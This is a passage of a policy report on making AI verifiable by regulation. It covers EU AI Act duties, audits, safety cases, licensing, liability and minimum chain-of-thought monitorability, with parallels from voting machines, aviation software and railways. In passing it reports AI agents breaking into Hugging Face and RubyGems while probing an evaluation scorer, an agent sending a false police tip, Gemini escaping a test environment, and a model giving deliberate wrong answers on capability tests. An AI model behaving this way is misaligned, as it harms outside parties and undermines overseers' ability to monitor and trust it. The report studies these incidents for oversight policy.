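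A regulator needs to know a design that works for nearly every company it regulates before it can set a design rule, and it needs an affordable way to measure results before it can set an outcome rule. Coglianese and Lazer think process rules are most useful where companies differ too much for one design and results are hard to measure. Food producers, for example, have to identify the points where contamination could occur and plan how to control them, because a government can't design every factory or test every meal. The regulator still needs enough expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one, and enough inspectors to check whether the company follows it.

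Outcome rules require much more testing when failures are rare. An inspector can count how often a warehouse robot hits something, but to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. Some failures, such as a model's deliberate wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities, also look like honest mistakes, so a tester may not know whether to count them.

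AI systems vary too much for a single required design, which favours process rules. But one limit on opaque serial depth could apply to all of the most capable language models, because only a few companies train them and most are variations on the transformer. The regulator would still have to know where to set the limit, and nobody has shown at what depth a model becomes too hard to monitor.

A proposal for AI chips better meets the conditions for a design rule. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that governments require *inference-only chips*, which can run existing models but are not practical for training new ones. A few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, and the regulator would mainly need to know which operations training requires. The rule would make it much easier to verify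 that nobody is training a new frontier model. It would also stop such training for perhaps ten years, a far greater burden on developers than any monitorability tax.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines all three kinds of rule. Its strictest design requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI that marks exams, selects job applicants or, like the second bank's neural network, scores people's creditworthiness.

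The first bank may be exempt from all these duties. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so a points table that the bank's staff drew up by hand would probably not count. A table might count if a program learned its points from past loans. This gives banks an incentive to choose a simple model, although the exemption is meant to define AI, not to reward readability.

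Articles 11 to 14 contain the duties that matter most for verification. A bank that develops its own system has to meet all of them.

| Article | What the bank has to produce | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11, documentation | A file on the system's logic, data, tests and main design choices, with reasons, before the system goes into use | How good the reasons must be |
| 12, logging | Software that automatically records events throughout the system's lifetime | Which events, and in how much detail |
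| 13, transparency | A system that users can interpret, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | How much transparency is "sufficient" |
| 14, human oversight | Controls that let a person understand, override and stop the system | How well the person must perform |

Article 11 is a process rule that requires the second bank to record why it chose a neural network and what tradeoffs it made. Developers often skip such explanations when time is short, so the requirement should help later auditors. But the bank would probably comply by writing that the network predicted defaults slightly better than a readable model, even if the difference was negligible.

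Article 12 comes closest to a design rule, because the bank has to build logging into the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. An inspector can easily check a log against these requirements.

For other high-risk systems, the log must cover events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system. The second bank could defend recording either every transaction that its network read or little more than the final score. It must keep the logs for at least six months, so the evidence may be gone if an applicant complains after eight, unless another law requires the bank to keep it longer. The article doesn't require tamper-evident logs. Still, it goes further than American state laws on AI safety.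 Those laws require developers to report incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they don't specify what evidence developers must keep.

Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to a general duty of verifiable design. It requires developers to design a system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is an outcome rule about the design, since it sets a result and lets the developer decide how to reach it. The first bank's table would meet it easily. The second bank could attach a tool that lists the supposed reasons for each score, but the list may not match what the network did. The Act doesn't settle whether an inaccurate explanation makes a system "sufficiently transparent".

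The duty is also owed to the system's users, here the bank's loan officers, and not to auditors or applicants. Article 86 gives some applicants a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. A bank could satisfy a loan officer and an applicant and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether religion affected the decision.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, avoid trusting the output too much, disregard the output and stop the system. Htin objects in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws like this require a human overseer without making sure the person can do the job. In a 2016 experiment he cites, every participant followed a robot during a simulated fire, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and there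 was a clearly marked exit.

Oversight is even harder when people use an AI system because it detects something they can't. A doctor can't confirm a tumour by eye if the model found it in correlations between pixels that no human can see. Htin warns that a rule requiring people to do what they can't reliably do turns them into a "liability sponge" that takes the blame for the system's design. He proposes that the law require features that support the overseer, such as a warning when a case differs from the training data, or a step where judges write down their own assessment before they see a computer's risk score. An inspector could check compliance with these design rules much more easily than whether oversight is "effective".

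The Act itself contains one such rule. When a system identifies someone remotely, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

### Standards, self-assessment and delayed dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to replace the Act's vague words with technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and one of their drafts deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. If a developer follows a standard, regulators presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*).

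Developers may ignore the standard, but then they must show by other means that they comply. For example, if the standard listed the events that a credit-scoring system must log, the second bank could either log them or spend money arguing that its own list was just as good. Most banks would presumably follow the standard, so in practice it would work much like a design rule. That gives the people who write it a lot of influence, and large companies can usually afford to send more experts to standards committees than consumer groups can.

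The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The resulting change, which Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) calls the first major amendment to the Act, came into force in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, gives the new dates:

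| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring, hiring and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. If the second bank launches its network in November 2027, the bank may be able to use it for years without meeting Articles 11 to 14. The bank would also have a reason not to redesign the network, even to make it more readable. The Act sets a final compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but not for a private bank's systems.

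No outsider has to approve the bank's system. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration, so the bank itself initially decides whether its network is transparent enough. Remote identification systems need an outside assessor unless the developer has followed harmonised standards in full, and AI in regulated products goes through the product's approval procedure. Authorities can investigate the bank later and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

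### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

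The developer must also keep a description of the model's architecture and main design choices and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could ask OpenAI how many times a model it offers in the EU runs through its layers, and compare the answer with Pachocki's statement about Astra, without publishing any trade secrets.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers readable reasoning mostly through examples of safeguards. Developers may filter out training data that could make a model's written reasoning unfaithful, or adopt new methods that give insight into that reasoning, but they can choose other safeguards instead.

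The provisions on outside access are firmer. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. After release, they must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. This access would be very useful for checking a model that reasons in text, but the developer of a latent-reasoning model could comply in full by handing over the little text the model writes.

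Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties, while one that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, but the Commission has to take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

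For general-purpose models, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. These are strong penalties for a process rule, but the Commission would struggle to use them against a decline in monitorability because neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum level of it.

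Hartzog, Richards and colleagues make a similar criticism of American policy in *Against AI Half Measures*. They argue that transparency does not produce accountability on its own and that lawmakers have to set substantive limits. The EU has gone further than the policies they criticise, since it can punish a company for managing its risks badly, but it still lets developers decide how readable their models' reasoning must be.

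### Audits and safety cases

Unlike the disclosure laws in California and New York, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit requirement is a process rule, and its effect on design depends on the audit standard. A limited audit, the cheapest kind that Brundage and colleagues describe, would not persuade a large developer to change its architecture. A standard that required the auditor to reach a firm conclusion might, because a model could then fail for being too opaque to check.

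An audit also needs consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who formerly led work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, it is an open question whether Congress will also require fixes when a model fails.

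A duty to present a *safety case* puts more of the burden on the developer. The developer has to argue, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A much simplified case for an AI agent might consist of three claims:

1. The agent cannot plan serious sabotage without writing out its reasoning.
2. A monitor that reads this reasoning catches at least 95% of attempts.
3. Staff can stop the agent before an attempt succeeds.

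All three claims have to hold. If OpenAI had made this case for Astra, a regulator could have questioned the first claim, because Astra can solve, without writing anything, mathematics problems that take people about half an hour. OpenAI might have answered that sabotage takes longer to plan, or based its case on Astra's actions instead of its reasoning. Either way, it would have had to fill the gap that the architecture or training had opened, whereas a disclosure law would require it only to report the gap.

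A legislature could ask for one case before training, when it can still influence the architecture, and another before release, when it can draw on how the new model behaves. The first could be short and cover the architecture, the planned rewards and the security of the training environment. The EU's Code already includes part of the second stage, since signatories have to give the AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

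When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Like a safety case, this makes confidence in the safeguards a condition for continuing, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the condition, whereas a legal duty would require it to persuade someone else. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

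### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer can't train or release a model until the government approves. Regulators can combine this with any rule, for instance by refusing a licence to a model that exceeds a depth limit or lacks a convincing safety case. The regulator has to know enough to make the decision, and has to make it quickly if delays are expensive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to licensing on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes:

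- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators with employee-like access inside companies;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

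Compliance with the waiting period is easy to check, but the wait only gives evaluators time. Whether 90 days is enough depends on how quickly they can verify the model, so a readable design would make the same delay more useful. If the law let developers proceed as soon as they met a verification standard, they would have a direct financial reason to choose such a design.

Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the outline would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. A ban would also need verification, because someone would have to determine whether a given model was too powerful to be legal.

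The US government has already restricted access to AI models without a licensing law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Such regulation also gives developers little guidance on design, because they can't know in advance what would satisfy the government.

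Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has instead suggested a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An industry body would probably find it easier to hire people who understand new architectures, but it could be slower to condemn a design that most of its members used.

### Liability for opaque design

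Courts can also make opacity expensive after an accident. In American negligence law, they often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Htin gives the traditional formula, under which a party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a more readable design would have cost a developer $5 million a year and that an accident would cause $800 million of harm. If the design would have reduced the annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, it would have prevented an average of $8 million in harm a year, and the developer should have used it. If it would have reduced the chance only to 1.5%, it would have prevented an average of $4 million a year, and leaving it out was reasonable. To win, the victim has to show that the larger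 reduction is the right estimate, but the opaque design hides much of the evidence.

Htin would therefore have courts presume negligence when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised risk management standard. He argues that making a model interpretable costs one developer less than checking an opaque one costs all its users. If 2,000 hospitals each spent $10,000 a year checking a model's answers, the total would be $20 million a year, four times the cost of the readable design in the example.

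The proposed defence weakens the incentive, however. Htin would accept the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, for instance, which is a process standard. A developer could document every step it recommends and still ship a model that nobody can interpret. Texas already offers developers a similar defence. To encourage verifiable design, a court would have to examine what the developer built as well as how it managed the work.

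The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. If the product is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link. Victims still have to show that the defect or the link is likely, although Htin describes the presumption as automatic. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. A company with good logs can defend itself much better.

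The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data. It would help someone hurt by a warehouse robot, but an applicant the second bank refused because of their religion would have to rely on discrimination law.

### A minimum level of monitorability

AI agents raise a further problem for accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with the incidents of that summer. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's had submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

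O'Keefe and Winter want models' reasoning to stay transparent so that companies can deploy the models safely and people can understand what went wrong when safety measures fail. According to *The Show Today is Canceled*, from the newsletter Dog Shirt Daily, they recommend that companies agree more formally on a minimum level of chain-of-thought monitorability and commit to advancing capabilities only if monitoring remains intact. They credit companies with generally trying to preserve monitorability, but think more aggressive policies might be necessary because capabilities are advancing so quickly while monitorability declines.

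The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument. Investigators can learn from logs which agents broke in and how. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The motive matters for prevention. If agents were curious about a scorer, a developer might change the evaluation, but agents trying to gain lasting access to other people's computers would require a different remedy.

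Courts hold companies responsible, not models, and can largely do so using logs, test results and internal messages. But a company's liability often depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm, and a model's earlier reasoning may show that the company had plenty of warning. This gives companies a reason to prefer models that write down less of their reasoning, which is an argument for making the minimum binding.

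Such a minimum would be an outcome rule, since a developer could use any architecture that passed. Its effect would depend on which tests it used. Astra would have failed a minimum based on OpenAI's test of deliberate wrong answers, and the company would have had to delay the release or find another way to detect such answers. Astra would have passed a minimum based on the decoy attacks if the monitor could see actions as well as reasoning.

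Legislators who fear setting a minimum too early could delay when it takes effect. LawAI (2026), from the institute that Winter directs, describes an *automatability trigger*, a clause that brings a rule into force only when software can check compliance cheaply. Under its model clause, a rule on exports of risky neural networks would take effect only once there is a tool that wrongly flags at most 1% of the networks outside the rule and misses at most 1% of those the rule covers. The tool must also cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company.

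A limit on opaque serial depth might meet such conditions soon, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published software that estimates it. The software would first have to become more precise, because its overestimates could wrongly put a model over the limit. Tests of monitorability are further from meeting the conditions, as companies still measure it in different ways. LawAI acknowledges that an official who opposes the rule in its example could block it by never declaring that a suitable tool exists.

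Waiting is also risky, because developers may move to latent reasoning in the meantime and can't easily go back. Winter and Charlie Bullock, a colleague at LawAI, argue more generally that governments should avoid overregulation while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. A temporary limit on architectures would fit this approach if it put little burden on developers, because it would keep open an option that is hard to recover.

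### Federal and state law in the United States

In early December 2026, Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier AI and no law that set aside state AI laws as a whole. The federal government relied on export controls, informal pressure and the voluntary White House accord. State laws such as those in California and Illinois therefore remained the main source of binding duties written specifically for frontier developers.

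The federal government has tried to limit those laws through *pre-emption*, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation but removed it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so each law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

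The congressional elections of November 2026 made federal legislation more likely, but not easy. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter AI regulation, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

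Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests that it question company staff under oath about OpenAI's claim that looping did little to reduce monitorability, and ask for all the experiments behind that claim. Such a hearing might reveal more about Astra's design than any state disclosure law has, but it would not impose any requirements on the next model.

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. A state that takes this advice has to consider which of its rules would survive a later federal law. Proposals to pre-empt state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports that experts disagree about what this means. Ordinary negligence and discrimination law would have the best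 chance of qualifying, since they apply to companies whether or not they use AI. An annual audit requirement for AI developers or a limit on opaque serial depth would be much more likely to be pre-empted, because it would apply only to AI.

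## How earlier requirements worked for voting machines, aircraft and railways

Three industries required designs to be checkable long before anyone proposed this for AI. In the United States, state laws made voluntary federal guidelines for voting machines binding. Aviation regulators accept a set of methods for airliner software but allow others. European railway standards grade techniques by strength of recommendation, and engineers are expected to explain why they left one out.

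### Software independence

After disputes over punch-card ballots in the 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 and gave election officials $3.65 billion. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), officials spent much of it on new equipment, including *direct-recording electronic machines*. These stored votes in computer memory, and many printed nothing that the voter could see. In July 2003, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities published a security analysis of what appeared to be one manufacturer's software. The Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)* credits the analysis with drawing public attention to the risk of tampering.

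The 2002 act required a permanent paper record for recounts, but a manufacturer could meet this requirement with a machine that printed its stored votes after the polls closed. If the software had recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, both the printout and the recount would repeat the error.

Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a stricter test in a draft for the committee that advises on federal voting guidelines. They called a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election result. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. The system fails the test if the adversary could then change the outcome with no risk of detection.

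A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots is software-independent because officials can count the same ballots by hand, but a paperless machine is not, because its memory is the only record of the votes. Rivest calls a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election. Some cryptographic systems are software-independent too, because they let voters check that the count includes their votes without revealing how they voted. Manufacturers can choose quite different designs, as long as people can check the result without trusting the software.

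Rivest considered it effectively impossible to find every error in complex voting software with the money available, so he proposed to "verify the election results, not the voting system". He thought it reasonable to ban software-dependent systems. If regulators allowed them, he wanted manufacturers to publish their source code and supply a formal proof that it was correct.

### How voluntary guidelines became binding

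Software independence was in the draft guidelines by August 2007. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* weighed it against several alternatives, including keeping the existing rules. The principle became mandatory only in version 2.0 of the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2021), almost 15 years after Rivest and Wack's draft.

"Mandatory" here means that a system must meet the requirement to get a federal certificate. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG)* explains that federal law doesn't require states to use certified machines, but states can require them. The Election Assistance Commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) counts 41 states that require some part of the federal programme. Some require a full certificate, while others require only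 tests against federal standards or by an accredited laboratory.

The wording of these laws affects whether they keep up with new versions of the guidelines. Ohio's can, because it refers to the guidelines "most recently adopted". Alabama's still refers to standards issued by the Federal Election Commission, which lost that responsibility in 2002. Some states' laws name old versions whose requirements conflict with version 2.0, so they could effectively prohibit the newer machines.

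Certification has also been slow and expensive. No manufacturer submitted a system under version 1.1 of the guidelines, adopted in 2015. The first system to meet version 2.0 received its certificate in July 2025, more than four years after that version appeared, and by May 2026 only two systems had been certified under it. The Election Assistance Commission reports that manufacturers typically pay a laboratory about $1 million to test a new system, which can involve 6,000 to 8,000 tests. Manufacturers expect the new machines to cost 20% to 50% more than the previous generation. Replacing all the country's voting equipment with them in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion.

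Most of that money would pay for things other than checkability, such as better security, better access for disabled voters and the replacement of worn-out machines. Adding paper records alone would cost much less. Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024* estimated that replacing the remaining paperless machines would cost about $37.5 million, at $8,500 for each of 4,407 precincts.

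### The retreat of paperless machines

In 2016, about 28% of registered voters lived in places that used only direct-recording machines, according to the Pew Research Center. Some of those machines printed a record that the voter could check. Verified Voting puts the share of registered voters in places with paperless machines at 22.4% that year and expected about 1.4% in 2024. Estimates of the share of votes with a paper record show the same trend:

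| Election | Share with a paper record | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | Brennan Center |
| 2020 | 93% | Brennan Center |
| 2024 | About 98% (forecast) | Brennan Center |
| 2026 | 96% (forecast) | Bipartisan Policy Center |

The first two figures come from the Brennan Center's review of the 2020 election, and the third comes from its forecast for 2024. The lower figure for 2026, from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), probably reflects a different estimation method, since no state has gone back to paperless machines.

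The 2021 guidelines can't have caused this change, because nearly all of it happened before any machine had a certificate under them. Russian cyberattacks during the 2016 election gave officials a reason to act, and Congress gave them $380 million in 2018 and $425 million in 2020. Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee passed laws requiring paper records by 2024. Georgia replaced its paperless machines under a court order (Center for Democracy & Technology, *No Simple Answers*, 2022). Money and state action put software independence into practice, though the idea itself may have influenced some of these decisions.

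Louisiana has struggled to replace its voting machines. It chose a manufacturer in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract because officials had mishandled the bidding. A 2021 law then added another round of assessment, and the state was still testing possible replacements when the Election Assistance Commission published its 2026 report. Sherman (2026) writes for PolitiFact that only Louisiana still has machines without a paper trail that voters can check, but Votebeat (2025) also lists a handful of counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana.

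A deadline can also cause problems. Many touchscreen voting systems print a code next to the voter's choices, and the scanner counts the code, which voters can't read. In 2024, Georgia passed a law to stop counting votes from these codes by July 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State election board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026) reports that the deadline seems to have created more confusion than confidence. Months before the midterm elections, the state still had not settled on a replacement, and the election board rejected an emergency switch to hand-marked ballots.

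### A record that few voters check

In 2026, about 27% of votes were expected to come from *ballot-marking devices*. The voter makes choices on a screen, the device prints a paper ballot, and the voter puts the ballot into a scanner. If the device prints the wrong name, the system depends on the voter reading the ballot and noticing, because a later audit only compares the count with ballots that are already wrong. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that officials can't reliably catch such faults by testing the devices either, since voters can use them in too many different ways.

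In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine prints their ballot incorrectly. In 2019 they set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines that they had modified to change one choice on every printed ballot. The 241 participants believed they were trying out a new kind of machine.

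| What voters received | Participants | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question after printing: had they reviewed each choice? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 39% |
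| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question after printing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Even among voters who looked at their ballots, most missed the error unless they had a list to compare with. The groups were small, and people may be more careful in a real election. But Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, also found that although most voters can check a printed ballot, most don't.

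Bernhard and colleagues show why the detection rate matters. Suppose a candidate leads by 1% in a polling place with 1,000 voters. Each switched vote changes the gap by two, so an attacker needs five successful switches to erase a lead of ten. If a share *d* of voters notice and correct their ballots, the average number of complaints is

complaints = 5d ÷ (1 − d)

With d = 0.8, the attacker causes 20 complaints, which officials would probably investigate. With d = 0.2, the attacker causes 1.25 complaints, and at the 6.6% rate found without prompts, about one for every three polling places. Officials could easily attribute so few complaints to voters' mistakes. In the experiment, 5 of the 44 participants who reported a change thought they might have caused it themselves.

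Rivest had assumed that enough voters would notice errors, and suggested more voter education if they didn't. The experiment supports more specific measures, such as having a poll worker speak to voters after the ballot prints. It also gives a reason to prefer hand-marked ballots for voters who can use them, since these voters mark the paper themselves, without software.

### Aircraft software and DO-178C

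Aviation regulators require evidence about an airliner's software before the aircraft carries passengers, because nothing like a recount can correct a flight afterwards. The usual way to provide this evidence is to follow *DO-178C*, a 2011 standard from the American aviation standards body RTCA, which its European counterpart publishes as ED-12C.

Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. The worst plausible effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many *objectives* the developer must meet. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

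| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | Required test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The last column concerns *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or its altitude reading is close to zero. (The rule is invented.)

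| Test | On the ground | Wheels spinning | Altitude near zero | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

Test 1 alone could be enough for Level C, because it runs the statement that allows reverse thrust. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, as Level B requires. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Comparing test 1 with test 2 shows this for the ground condition, test 1 with test 3 for the wheels, and test 3 with test 4 for the altitude. Four tests are therefore enough, rather than all eight combinations. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

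Developers have to derive the tests from the software's requirements, not from the code. If the tests never run some part of the program, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. An auditor can trace each line of code back to a requirement and forward to a test. This takes a lot of skilled work, especially at Level A, and developers have to repeat part of it after every change. The DO-333 supplement lets them replace some tests with formal proofs.

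In Advisory Circular 20-115D, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with airworthiness rules, but does not require it. A manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade the FAA to accept it. Few have much reason to try, because the standard route is predictable and a new one could delay the aircraft. The EU's harmonised standards for AI are meant to work in much the same way, except that most developers of high-risk AI will assess their own compliance.

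### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The software met its requirements, and compliance with DO-178C shows little more than that. The mistakes were in the requirements and the safety assessment behind them. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, so it rated this failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without adequately reassessing the effects a faulty sensor could then have.

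The FAA delegates much of its certification work to authorised employees of the manufacturer, who know the aircraft better than most officials could. The agency doesn't have enough specialists to replace them all, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA officials had lacked important information about MCAS.

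American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event. A law passed in December 2020 made it harder for manufacturers to control what the FAA knows. It requires them to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and although their employees can still act on the FAA's behalf, the agency now has a say over which ones.

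Delegated certification is a poor model for frontier AI unless the regulator keeps some ability of its own to check the work. OpenAI's embedded assessors are more independent than Boeing's authorised employees because they work for other organisations, but OpenAI still controls which staff they may interview.

### Machine learning in European aviation

An auditor can learn almost nothing about a neural network from structural coverage. The program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph may execute nearly every line. What the network has learned is in its weights, which no engineer wrote to meet a particular requirement.

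The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed filling the gap with *learning assurance*. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that the training data represent them. Developers then test the trained model on separate data and show that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. The paper covers models that stop learning before they enter service, so the version in use is the one that was checked.

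At the start of 2026, Europe's rules for AI in aviation were still a proposal. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It sets out a general framework, and further rules have to apply it to particular areas such as aircraft design. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI.

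EASA is therefore starting with limited uses and frozen models, while developers of general-purpose AI already sell agents that write software and use the web. EASA's slower approach delays some useful products, but it gives the agency a chance to find out whether its evidence predicts safe behaviour before people depend on the systems.

### Graded techniques on the railways

Railway software has a *safety integrity level* from 1, the lowest, to 4, the highest, according to how much safety depends on it. (Software with little or no bearing on safety has level 0.) The European standard EN 50128, whose 2011 edition was the main reference until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, lists dozens of techniques and grades each one for every level:

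- *mandatory*: the developer has to use it;
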